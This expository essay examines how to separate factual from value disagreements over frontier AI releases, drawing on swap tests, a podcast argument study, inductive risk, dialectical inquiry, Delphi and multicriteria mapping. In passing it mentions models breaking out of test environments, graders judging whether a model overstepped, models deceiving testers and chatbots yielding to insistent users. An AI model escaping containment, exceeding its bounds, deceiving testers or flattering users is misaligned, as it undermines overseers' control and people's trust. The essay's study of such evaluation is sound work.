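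The ratio L/B leaves out rights. A member of the citizens' panel might hold that nobody may expose people to a risk of death without their consent, however large the benefit. She could try to express this with an enormous L, but that would forbid a release with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, which she may not intend. She objects to the lack of consent, which no value of L/B can represent.

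The formula also ignores who is harmed. Suppose the benefits go to a developer's paying customers and the losses would fall on people in countries where the model isn't sold. If the two groups changed places, the sum would be the same, yet many people would find the second case much less objectionable. The formula also ranks dangers by expected loss, which some people reject, as in the earlier example of a $200 billion disaster.

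Whoever poses the question also chooses the options. For example, asking whether to release a model or refuse leaves out releasing it to vetted users first, which a party that refuses full release might accept.

L/B also depends partly on facts. The panel's figure is 20 times the developer's. If that is because the panel expects a catastrophe to kill 20 times as many people, the disagreement is factual. To find out, someone has to ask both parties to weigh the same catastrophe, with a stated number of deaths, against the same set of benefits.

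A last difficulty is that people's values can affect what they believe about p. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues with 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two fictitious studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for half of the students. The students gave higher ratings to the study that supported their view, whichever method it used, and their views became more extreme.

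Plous later found something similar with technological accidents that stopped short of catastrophe. After reading about one, supporters of the technology felt safer and opponents felt less safe. In the same way, the AI break-ins of summer 2026 could reassure a developer because people contained them and alarm a regulator because they happened.

A swap test can show which number separates two verdicts, but not why each party believes its number. If the developer's 0.1% estimate partly reflects its wish to release, evidence may change that estimate less than the test suggests. But inferring beliefs from interests would be a mistake. MacCoun was surprised to learn from surveys that most scientists funded by tobacco companies acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer.

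### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out whether disagreements about values or about facts are more common in real arguments about AI. They used the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews in which researchers, technology executives and others often discuss AI. The September 2026 version of their study covers all but two of the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026.

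No human could compare that many arguments by hand, so they used language models. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two answers and made the final call. The work went as follows:

1. The models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They broke each summary into conclusions and the premises supporting them, and sorted the premises into the five kinds set out earlier. They also filled in premises that a guest seemed to rely on without stating.
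3. On each topic they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and kept the pairs that no single person could consistently believe.
4. For each such pair they looked for premises that contradicted each other, and marked a contradiction as a *root* if it didn't depend on any of the others.

One pair is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. LeCun thinks people overstate catastrophic risk, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligent AI. The models found seven contradictions between them, three of which were roots. In the first, LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards, while Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves beyond what any safety guarantee covers. Four other disagreements depend on this one, such as whether better AI is automatically safer. The other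 two roots are whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people can rely on inventing countermeasures, as they have in the past, when there is no second chance. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

The models extracted 1,943 conclusions from the whole corpus. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and they produced 7,526 pairs in real disagreement. Another 120 conclusions concerned jobs and produced 869 such pairs. The next table breaks down the root disagreements by kind, alongside each kind's share of all the premises in the same arguments.

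| Kind of premise | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: premises | Jobs: roots | Jobs: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

(Definitions make up the small remainder.)

The two columns for each topic differ because guests talked a great deal about how things stand now but disagreed mostly about causes and the future. On jobs, nearly half of the roots of disagreement were forecasts, chiefly about whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did. Evaluations made up a smaller share of the disagreement than of the conversation.

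The results for AI companionship were different. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, says that such systems can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good that people want from company, so more data on loneliness wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Causal claims still made up 42.3% of the roots on this topic, but evaluations made up 33.4% of all contradictions, including those that weren't roots, compared with 25.6% of premises.

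That excess of evaluations could be due to chance. There were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions about companionship, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about -5 to +21 points. Three quarters of the paired conclusions were also compatible with each other. For example, one guest might say that chatbots are good for people who have nobody to talk to, and another that they are a bad substitute for friends. Both could be right.

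The models' work was only partly checked. Two doctoral students compared 200 of the extracted arguments with 30 of the summaries, found nothing invented, and accepted 196 without reservation. In an earlier round, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. The second round used the same 30 summaries, so it is a weaker check than a fresh sample would have been. More importantly, the students checked only whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly. Nobody checked in the same way whether the contradictions that the models labelled causal were really causal, and the percentages depend on those labels.

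Values are particularly hard to sort this way because people often leave them unstated. The models classified 42.5% of evaluative premises as implicit, compared with about 9% of claims about current facts. Koçak and colleagues respond that their method recovers unstated values, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long collaboration between opposing experts also traced the dispute to disagreements about causes and forecasts. The second point is stronger, because experts who talk for months have time to reveal what they care about, while a language model can only guess at it from a summary.

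The 11.1% is also weak evidence of how a citizens' panel and a developer would differ, because Lex Fridman's guests include many scientists and entrepreneurs but few regulators and hardly any ordinary citizens. People who build technology for a living may share more values with one another than members of the public do.

The guests' conclusions were also mostly about how dangerous AI is. The conclusion that superintelligence can't be controlled needs no evaluative premise, but the conclusion that governments should forbid it needs at least one, because a description of the world doesn't by itself imply what anyone ought to do. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio come closer to policy when they discuss jobs. Both expect AI to eliminate many jobs, but they disagree on two causal questions and two evaluative ones. One of the evaluative questions is whether the people hurt by a change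 need urgent help even if the change benefits people on average. A study of conclusions about what to do would probably find more disagreements about values.

The number of disagreements doesn't measure their importance. In the swap test, the developer and the citizens' panel agree about the probability and differ on only one value judgment, which accounts for their whole disagreement. Two people might have nine causal disagreements and one about values, settle all nine causal ones, and still reach opposite verdicts.

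### Do facts and values come apart?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen remarked that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models used to analyse the podcasts labelled this remark an evaluation, which is reasonable, but the remark is about how much evidence a factual claim needs. If values help determine that, they are already part of the factual side of the dispute.

Dupré's *Fact and Value* describes a common view that science deals only in facts, and that values come in when people decide how to apply those facts. The Denver procedure and the swap test both rely on something like this view. Rudner challenged it in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad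 a mistake would be. For example, we demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim, including the harm that may follow.

Suppose testers want to show that a model breaks out of its test environment in fewer than one run in 1,000. They can claim this with 95% confidence after about 3,000 independent runs without a break-out, and with 99% confidence after about 4,600. Statistics doesn't determine which level of confidence to demand. Someone who fears a break-out more than a delay has reason to demand the higher one. After 3,500 runs without a break-out, two testers could therefore agree about what happened in every run but disagree about whether the model "has been shown to be safe enough to release".

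The swap test keeps p apart from L/B on the assumption that testers should only report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner objected that anyone who reports a probability of 0.1% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.1%, and so must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be good enough.

Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* develops the reply with an experiment from 1978. Researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful slide healthy risks making dioxin look safer than it is, and calling it cancerous risks needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards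 in Maine. So values can affect even the raw data, before anyone has calculated a probability.

Records of AI behaviour also contain borderline cases. If a model under test opens a file without being told to, a grader must decide whether it has gone out of bounds. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber depends on thousands of such decisions. A developer that worries about false alarms and a regulator that worries about missed violations could grade the same logs differently and get different values of p. In a swap test, their disagreement would look purely factual.

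But even where there is inductive risk, the values behind an estimate may not change it much, and testers can check whether they do. They could grade the logs twice, once counting every doubtful step as a violation and once counting none. Suppose p is 0.4% on the strict reading and 0.1% on the lenient one. Given their own values of L/B, the developer and the regulator would release on either reading and the panel would refuse on either, so the grading doesn't change anyone's verdict. If p were 0.7% on the strict reading, the regulator would refuse on that reading and release on the lenient one, and the parties would know they had to argue about how to grade doubtful steps.

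The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* that many words describe and evaluate at the same time. In his best-known example, calling a teacher "cruel" both describes and condemns his behavior, and someone who didn't grasp why cruelty is bad would have trouble applying the word to new cases. Arguments about AI are full of such words, including "deceptive", "reckless", "misuse" and "harm". Even the Denver experts had to go beyond ballistics to decide which injuries were "serious".

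Some such claims are hard to classify as facts or values, but one can still ask what people disagree about when they dispute a particular word. If two people disagree about whether a model "deceived" its testers, they can first check whether they agree about what it wrote and what its training rewarded. If they do, the remaining questions are whether to call that deception and what should follow if it is. Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values can be useful for some purposes, but he denied that the distinction divides all claims into two classes, one open to reason and the other not.

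Neither Rudner nor Douglas concludes that people should stop trying to tell facts from values. Douglas says that evidence and values are different, however mixed they become in accounts of the world, and she wants scientists to discuss the value judgements in their work openly. Rudner thought that objectivity lies partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains. These views are a reason to separate facts from values carefully, and to let the parties challenge the ratings as well as the weights. Hammond, with Harvey and Hastie, continued to make the practical case for separation in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, which argues that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary dispute. This fairly describes Denver before the experts rated the bullets. Proposals for a science court, which Mazur (1981) discusses in *Separating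 Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, depend on much the same separation.

Putnam also worried about how people use the distinction. VirtualSalt's *A Summary Critique of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2021) quotes his observation that it is easier to say "that's a value judgment", meaning mere preference, than to examine one's convictions. A developer could use a swap test this way, by announcing that the citizens' panel just has different values and ending the discussion there. The two sides could instead examine those values. The panel refuses any chance of catastrophe above 0.05%, so the developer could ask whether its members accept higher chances of comparable disasters from dams or chemical plants and, if so, why AI is different. The panel could ask the developer whether it would still accept a 1% chance if its own staff's families bore the whole risk.

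## How do dialectical methods work, and what have trials of them found?

The developer and the citizens' panel could question each other more usefully if each knew what assumptions the other's case depended on. Few people have listed the assumptions behind their own case, let alone an opponent's. Dialectical methods are procedures for listing both. The original form, dialectical inquiry, is a debate over two opposed plans built from opposed assumptions.

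The management researcher Richard Mason introduced dialectical inquiry to business planning in his 1969 paper *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*. He wanted a technique that would expose the assumptions under a plan and suggest better ones, and he thought existing techniques often failed at both. He tried his own at RMK Abrasives, where two groups of senior executives held almost opposite views of how the business worked. Mason took ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that each could support either group's plan. The executives had believed they were arguing about the figures. After Mason presented both cases to them, they drew up a new plan.

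### From opposed plans to lists of assumptions

Mason, Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff later expanded the debate into a longer procedure, strategic assumption surfacing and testing. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* divides it into five phases:

1. The organisers form groups of six to eight people. Members of a group should get on well, but the groups should differ as much as possible in knowledge and outlook, and each starts from a different policy.
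2. Each group meets alone and lists what its policy takes for granted. Going through the stakeholders one at a time helps, since a policy usually assumes something about each of them.
3. Each group drops any assumption whose opposite would make no real difference. It rates the others by how important they are to the policy and how certain they are to be true.
4. The groups meet. A spokesperson for each presents its list while the others ask only clarifying questions. Then everyone debates the combined list, accepts what they agree on, and tries to modify the remaining assumptions until they can agree on those too.
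5. Participants propose new assumptions to resolve whatever is still in dispute. Anything they can't resolve becomes a question for research. When the decision is due, they debate once more, judge which set of assumptions is best and choose a policy.

A group can use the ratings from the third phase to decide what to research first. The policy rests on the assumptions rated both important and certain. It could most easily go wrong on those rated important but uncertain, so research should start with them.

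### An example: publishing a model's weights

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and has to decide whether to publish its weights. The developer forms two groups. One wants to publish the weights and includes a university researcher and the owner of a small software firm. The other wants to keep them private and includes a hospital's head of computer security and a police investigator.

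The publishing group's first list includes the assumption that publication will make the company popular with programmers. Its members ask whether they would still publish if this were false, and they drop the assumption because they would. After both groups prune their lists this way, four pairs of assumptions remain.

| Subject | Publish the weights | Keep the weights private | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
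| Rivals | An equally capable model will be free to download within six months. | No equally capable model will be free to download for two years. | Important, uncertain |
| Attack and defence | Free access will help people who repair software more than people who attack it. | Attackers will use the model faster than hospitals can install repairs. | Important, uncertain |
| Recall | Nobody can withdraw published weights, so users can rely on keeping the model. | Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the company can't undo a mistake. | Important, certain |
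| Priorities | Freeing researchers from dependence on one supplier matters more than preventing some extra break-ins. | Preventing those break-ins matters more than freeing researchers from one supplier. | Important, certainty unclear |

As at RMK Abrasives, both sides build on the same fact, that nobody can withdraw published weights, and in the fourth phase they accept it as common ground. They can also agree on how to investigate the first two pairs. Forecasters can study how the gap between the best private models and the best downloadable ones has changed over time. To learn more about attack and defence, the company could give isolated copies of the model to two teams and time how long one takes to build attacks and the other to produce repairs.

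The last pair doesn't fit the ratings. A member who calls it "certain" that independence matters more than preventing break-ins may mean that she holds the view firmly, or that everyone ought to share it. "Certain" means something different when applied to the forecast about rivals. If the groups can't agree, the procedure refers the question to research, but data on software can't establish how much a researcher's independence is worth.

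In the fifth phase, someone suggests giving the maintainers of widely used software four months of private access and then publishing. The plan depends on four months being long enough to repair the worst flaws. If it is, many members of both groups might accept the plan, which neither group had listed at the start. Mitroff thought the main purpose of the debate was to invent such alternatives.

But the final phase also merges the positions. To finish on time, the groups might settle on a forecast that a rival will publish an equal model in 15 months, halfway between their own forecasts. A reader of the written plan couldn't tell that neither group believed this.

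A version for setting out the disagreement would stop after the debate in the fourth phase, before anyone changes an assumption to reach agreement. It would include both lists with their ratings, the assumptions that everyone accepts, and the pairs still in dispute. Each disputed pair needs to be labelled as concerning a fact, a forecast, a cause or a value, and each factual pair also needs a note of what evidence would settle it.

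The record should also include each person's answer to a swap question. Suppose the publishing group's members consider what they would do if no rival would publish an equal model for two years. The owner of the small firm says she would wait, while the university researcher says he would publish anyway. Only her position depends on the forecast about rivals, a difference that the group's common list did not show.

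### Critics and maps

Devil's advocacy takes less work than dialectical inquiry because the critic, a person or a group, attacks a plan without having to propose another. In the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, the critic can write a report or confront the plan's author in front of the decision-makers, who then accept the plan, modify it or develop it again. Cosier, a management researcher who questioned the early claims for dialectical inquiry, says the basic difference is that dialectical inquiry requires an alternative course of action. He suggests that a group might get the benefits of examining its assumptions without proposing an alternative.

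That may be right for a company looking for weak points in its own plan. In a dispute between parties, though, a single critic gives an advantage to the side whose plan isn't criticized. A critic of the publishing plan would question the forecast that an equal model will be available within six months, but wouldn't mention that the other group's two-year forecast is just as uncertain. Keeping the weights private would then look safer only because nobody had criticized it, so a fair procedure would need a critic for each plan.

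Argument maps do without the contest. Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel, who studied planning and design, proposed in 1970 that groups record their discussions as issues, positions and arguments. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer, and arguments support or oppose positions. Part of a map for the example might look like this:

- Issue: Should the company publish the weights?
  - Position: Publish now.
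    - For: Researchers would no longer depend on one supplier.
    - Against: Attackers would have the model before hospitals had repaired their software.
  - Position: Publish after four months of private access for software maintainers.
    - For: Maintainers could repair the worst flaws first.
    - Against: Some hospitals need far longer than four months to install repairs.
  - Position: Keep the weights private.
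    - For: The company could still correct a mistake.
    - Against: An equal model will soon be available anyway.

Any argument can raise a new issue, such as how long hospitals take to install repairs. The map can include every position people hold and needs no final synthesis. Its weakness is that an argument nobody relies on takes up as much space as one that decides somebody's position. Adding the importance ratings from assumption surfacing, along with the raters' names, would largely correct this.

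### What happened in the trials

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the half-century after Mason's study. Case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy.

Field researchers worked with real managers on real problems, but they couldn't know what the same managers would have decided without the debate. Experimenters could compare methods, but some of them tested a version of dialectical inquiry very different from Mason's. In 1978 Cosier and two colleagues had 108 business students manage a small simulated shop through eight rounds of decisions. Partway through, some students received a plan and a counterplan, some a plan and a critique, and some a single plan from an expert. A control group received nothing. Students with a critique earned more than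 those with a counterplan or an expert's plan in all three simulated markets. But none of the students had to defend a plan against people who rejected it, and Fjermestad found that results depended partly on whether participants took an active part.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the methods more fairly in 1986. Groups of business students worked through a company case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus, and judges rated their recommendations and assumptions. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. A developer and a regulator who have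 to deal with each other for years might care about that as much as about the quality of one decision.

The conflict methods may lead to better decisions because argument makes fuller use of what each member knows. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than the average of their members working individually, while consensus groups did not. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that the conflict methods also led to better decisions among middle managers who were rising quickly in their careers, not only among students. Managers who used these methods also re-examined their own assumptions more.

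The finding about satisfaction has been less consistent. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computer business game in place of the written case. They used 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers, and divided each set evenly among the two conflict methods, consensus and a control condition. This time participants were more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, and many found the debates exhilarating, perhaps because people mind arguing less when it is part of a game. Two groups of managers per method are too few to support firm conclusions about managers.

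Chanin and Simko also report that dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning, by which they mean that groups using it spent more on factories and research. They prefer this measure to the opinions of judges. But a company can invest too much, so higher spending doesn't establish that a decision was good.

Charles Schwenk pooled earlier results in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) and concluded that neither method was better at introducing conflict into decisions. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), his 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise write that past research found both methods better than relying on an expert's plan. The case for using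 some form of organised opposition is therefore much stronger than the case for preferring one form over the other.

Most of these trials assigned people to oppose a plan, whatever they privately thought of it. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared role-played with sincere dissent and found that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking. This is plausible because listeners can discount a critic they know is acting. De Dreu and Weingart cite a related 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, in which teams made better decisions if their members had disagreed before the discussion. Disputes over frontier AI already have sincere dissenters, so nobody needs to appoint one. But De Dreu and Weingart also note that the theorists who first saw benefits in conflict expected those benefits at low levels of conflict, and disputes over frontier AI are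 often heated.

### Parties with something to lose

A student who argues over a business case loses nothing if the other side wins. More importantly, everyone in these experiments had the same goal. The students running the simulated shop all wanted it to make money, so the researchers could measure success by its profits. A developer and a citizens' panel have no such shared measure if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. The trials support using organised opposition to find better ways to reach a shared goal, but they provide little evidence about parties with different goals. For those parties, a better result might be that each can state the other's assumptions correctly. Researchers could easily test this, but these trials measured the quality of decisions.

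People can also have financial reasons to misstate their assumptions. A developer about to sell shares to the public may not want to write down that its safeguards could be easy to remove, since the document might be used against it in court. It might also rate "rivals will publish anyway" as certain, because that makes its own decision to publish look harmless. A confidential first round could ease the legal concern, and outside forecasters could check the ratings.

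Chanin and Simko doubted that companies would find people willing to attack a plan by contradicting it completely. If the chief executive already favours publication, employees who write the counterplan may be risking their careers. Chanin and Simko proposed an alternative, *dialectical exchange*, in which each group prepares a plan, hands it to the other and then argues for the plan it has received. This would protect the employees, since nobody could tell from their arguments what they believed. It would also show whether each side understood the other's case. But the participants would not be arguing sincerely, and sincerity seemed to be what made dissent useful in Nemeth's experiments. The exchange therefore probably suits an argument inside one company better than a meeting of real opponents.

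The field studies more closely resemble disputes over frontier AI in one respect, because the executives at RMK Abrasives had their own business at stake. But they all worked for one company, and a company's leaders can make everyone follow one plan. Fjermestad notes that leadership was clearly involved in the case and field studies and missing from the experiments, which may help to explain why their results differ. Developers, regulators and the public have no shared leadership. The forecasters and AI specialists who debated extinction risk had none either, but their dispute was mostly about facts.

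### AI systems as opponents

It can be hard to find an opponent willing to talk about a divisive subject. CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, provides a chatbot as the opponent. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues built it for disputes such as those over abortion, immigration and war (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026). They use "radical moral disagreement" to mean a dispute in which people's positions are bound up with their identity and there is often no principled middle ground.

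Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base the design on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill argued that an opposing view deserves to be taken seriously because it may be right, or may be wrong but contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely wrong, arguing with it helps people understand why they hold their own view, which otherwise becomes "dead dogma", a belief held from habit. None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree at the end. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues therefore criticise chatbots whose makers count it as a success when users move towards the middle of an opinion scale. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, but may also have got tired or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative.

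A conversation with CONSIDER has five stages. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular action in a particular war was justified. An AI agent then asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to correct. A second agent uses the summary to write an opposing profile, with core values, non-negotiable commitments, and a main reason for rejecting the user's position. A third agent argues from that profile, asks questions, and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about cause and effect or about which moral commitment comes first. Finally, other models analyse the transcript for points of agreement and disagreement, the moral concerns that came up, and how far the user admitted uncertainty.

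Writing the profile before the argument starts is a sensible precaution. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that chatbots tend to give way when a user insists, and a chatbot with a fixed position to defend has less room to change its position. No trial has tested the prototype's effects on users, so it is not known whether the precaution works. Sixteen experts who tried the prototype at a seminar in February 2026 worried that an argument might entrench people's views, that users would try to win, and that they might come to prefer a chatbot to the harder work of talking to people. Users who return often may also begin to describe their own values in the chatbot's words.

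For disputes about frontier AI, CONSIDER's inability to look anything up may matter more than any of these. Its designers also told it to explore a user's evidence without necessarily disputing it. If a user defends publishing a model's weights by claiming that an equally capable model is already free to download, the chatbot can ask what would follow if that were true, but it can't check whether it is. Two people could therefore spend a long time clarifying their values without discovering that the claim is false, even if a quick search would have shown it.

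In *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (2026), Gray Cox, a philosopher who works in peace studies, had Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o argue about a proposal for making AI systems behave well, without human participants. One model defended the proposal and another criticised it, in all six possible pairings of defender and critic. Each side sent six messages per pairing, for a total of 72. Claude also assessed every exchange and summarised it in plain language.

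Cox reports that the models raised different objections, so a proposal's author would learn more from several critics than from one. Claude asked how anyone could tell whether an AI system had really developed moral commitments or had only learned to imitate them. The pattern is otherwise unclear, because Cox attributes worries about scale to Gemini and worries about bias to GPT-4o in his abstract, but the examples in his results show the reverse. Each model was the critic in only two dialogues, and he ran none in which a model argued with a copy of itself. Some of the variety might therefore have appeared with a single model run several times.

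Cox also takes longer messages as a sign that the dialogue deepened. The average length rose from 6,628 characters in the first two turns to 9,414 in the next three, but he had asked for more detailed mechanisms in those turns, and a longer message doesn't necessarily contain deeper reasoning. The dialogues were about his own proposal, no human experts rated them, and Claude helped to analyse the results and write the paper.

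Even so, models could be useful in the second phase of assumption surfacing, when each group lists the assumptions behind its policy. A model given the publishing group's plan may identify an assumption that eight like-minded people have missed. The groups would still have to decide which of the suggested assumptions their policies depend on. If GPT-4o generates an objection, that is not evidence that any regulator or patient holds it.

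### Positions that belong to neither side

One objection to two-sided debate is that it creates the sides. People with mixed views have to join a group, and they may believe in its policy more after defending it for an afternoon. The debate can't have created the two camps at RMK Abrasives, because they existed before Mason arrived. In the model weights example, however, the developer created the sides by asking whether to publish.

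The rules for forming groups make this worse. Grouping people who get on well keeps meetings pleasant but makes differences within a group easier to overlook. The researcher and the owner of the small firm both signed the publishing group's list, and only the swap question revealed that she would wait if rivals were two years behind. CONSIDER has a similar limitation because it generates only one opposing profile for each user. Someone who wants to publish after four months disagrees both with people who would publish now and with people who never would, but will meet only one opponent.

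Having only two sides has some advantages. Each assumption meets its direct opposite, and nobody can avoid a hard choice by taking a vague middle position. It also limits the work, because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of groups. Two groups make one pair, four make six, and ten make 45.

Four groups seem manageable. Ralph Kilmann, who developed the systematic form of the method with Mitroff and Emshoff in 1979, uses that number in Kilmann Diagnostics' *Break the Vicious Cycle of Groupthink Using Assumptional Analysis*. Each group starts from its own conclusion. For the model weights, the four conclusions might be to publish now, publish after four months, give the weights only to approved institutions, or keep them private.

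Extra groups matter most if the procedure stops before the synthesis. With two groups, the plan for four months of private access appeared only in the final phase, so a record that ended with the debate would have left it out. But a developer choosing the four starting positions might never think of handing the weights to a public body, even though that could be the regulator's first choice. It would be better to ask people what they want before forming any groups, and to let members note where they disagree with their own group's list.

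## How can many positions be mapped without averaging them?

A developer that asks 50 people what they want before forming any groups may get 50 different answers. That is too many to debate in one meeting, and averaging them would lose the reasons behind them. Policy Delphi, multicriteria mapping, Q methodology and Polis can be used to record many positions and see which are similar. Each method can still merge people's views, though at a different stage.

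### Policy Delphi

In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, usually until they roughly agree. Murray Turoff reversed the aim in a version he introduced in 1969 and described in print a year later. He thought that a policy question has no experts, only informed advocates and referees. His policy Delphi therefore looks for the strongest opposing views and hands them to whoever has to decide. It works like this:

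1. At least two organisers, so that one can check the other, recruit between 10 and 50 people who know the issue and represent its main interests. They prepare a factual summary and a first list of options.
2. In the first round, participants rate the options, add any that are missing and state the assumptions behind their ratings.
3. The organisers shorten the comments, remove duplicates and send everything back. Participants now rate the arguments as well as the options.
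4. In the third round, participants see how the ratings were distributed, explain their side of the sharpest disagreements and rate everything again. A fourth round helps if feelings are strong.

Turoff used four scales, each with four points and no neutral answer, although people may always reply "no judgement".

| Scale | What people rate | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Very desirable | Very undesirable |
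| Feasibility | Options | Definitely feasible | Definitely unfeasible |
| Importance | Arguments | Very important | Unimportant |
| Confidence | Arguments | Certain | Unreliable |

Suppose 20 people rate the plan to give software maintainers four months of private access to a model and then publish its weights. If ten call it very desirable and ten very undesirable, the average falls in the middle of the scale. Twenty people with mild opinions could produce the same average, so the organisers report the whole distribution of ratings.

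The ratings of the arguments then help to explain the split. The disagreement is factual if both halves think it very important whether maintainers can repair the worst flaws in four months, but one half is certain that they can and the other finds the claim unreliable. If everyone is certain that they can but only half think it important, the two halves probably differ about what matters.

Anonymity lets a developer's employee criticise the developer, and lets people change their minds without losing face. Over several rounds, it also makes opponents harder to dismiss. Turoff noticed that people with strong views tend to assume at first that the other side has misunderstood, so they send a few comments to clarify. They start to argue carefully only in the third round, when the objections remain.

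Organisers who don't explore people's arguments end up with little more than a poll. In one early exercise, about 80 residents of San Mateo County in California rated options for their county government on a seven-point scale of agreement. The organisers learned where people differed but did not explore why. Even a careful policy Delphi depends heavily on how its organisers word the items and shorten the comments. Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* found that conventional Delphi studies fell short of professional standards for designing questions, choosing participants and checking reliability. A policy Delphi seeks disagreement instead of consensus, but that doesn't correct any of these faults.

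### Multicriteria mapping

In a policy Delphi, everyone rates the same list, whereas in multicriteria mapping each participant also chooses the criteria for judging the options. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed the method. According to the STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping*, it began in a 1997 collaboration on genetically modified (GM) foods between industry, government, academics and campaign groups.

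An interview takes two to three hours, judging by the timings that Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025) give in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, and has four steps:

1. The participant looks at a few core options that everybody assesses, and may add others (10 to 20 minutes).
2. The participant chooses the criteria (10 to 20 minutes).
3. The participant gives each option two scores on each criterion, one pessimistic and one optimistic, and explains them (60 to 90 minutes).
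4. The participant weights the criteria by importance (10 to 20 minutes).

An option's value for that participant is then

value = sum over the criteria of (weight × score)

worked out once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones.

This example returns to the dispute over publishing a model's weights, with invented figures. For simplicity, the hospital's security head and the university researcher use the same two criteria and agree on every score out of 100. Publishing now scores 10 to 30 for hospital safety and 90 to 100 for researchers' independence. Publishing after four months scores 30 to 70 for safety and 70 to 90 for independence, and keeping the weights private scores 60 to 80 for safety and 10 to 20 for independence. The security head gives safety 80% of the weight and the researcher gives it 30%.

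| Option | Security head | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 26–44 | 66–79 |
| Publish after four months | 38–74 | 58–84 |
| Keep private | 50–68 | 25–38 |

Both the security head and the researcher prefer the four-month plan if maintainers can repair a lot in that time. If maintainers can repair only a little, the security head would keep the weights private and the researcher would publish them now. Their values differ a great deal, but their first choices depend on how much maintainers can repair in four months, which somebody could investigate.

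Averaging the midpoints of the two people's ranges gives 54 for publishing now, 64 for the four-month plan and 45 for keeping the weights private. The four-month plan scores highest, although neither person puts it first at the midpoints. It may well be a sensible compromise, but the pooled scores don't show that the case for it depends on quick repairs. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing to both people.

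Stirling's method allows averaging but doesn't require it. The software can show each participant's rankings separately, but Coburn and her co-authors also include a chapter on aggregating scores across perspectives, so whether a study keeps participants' rankings separate depends on the analyst.

The manual also distinguishes criteria from principles. A participant can use a principle to rule out an option, however well it does otherwise. This would suit the member of the citizens' panel who objected to exposing people to risk without their consent.

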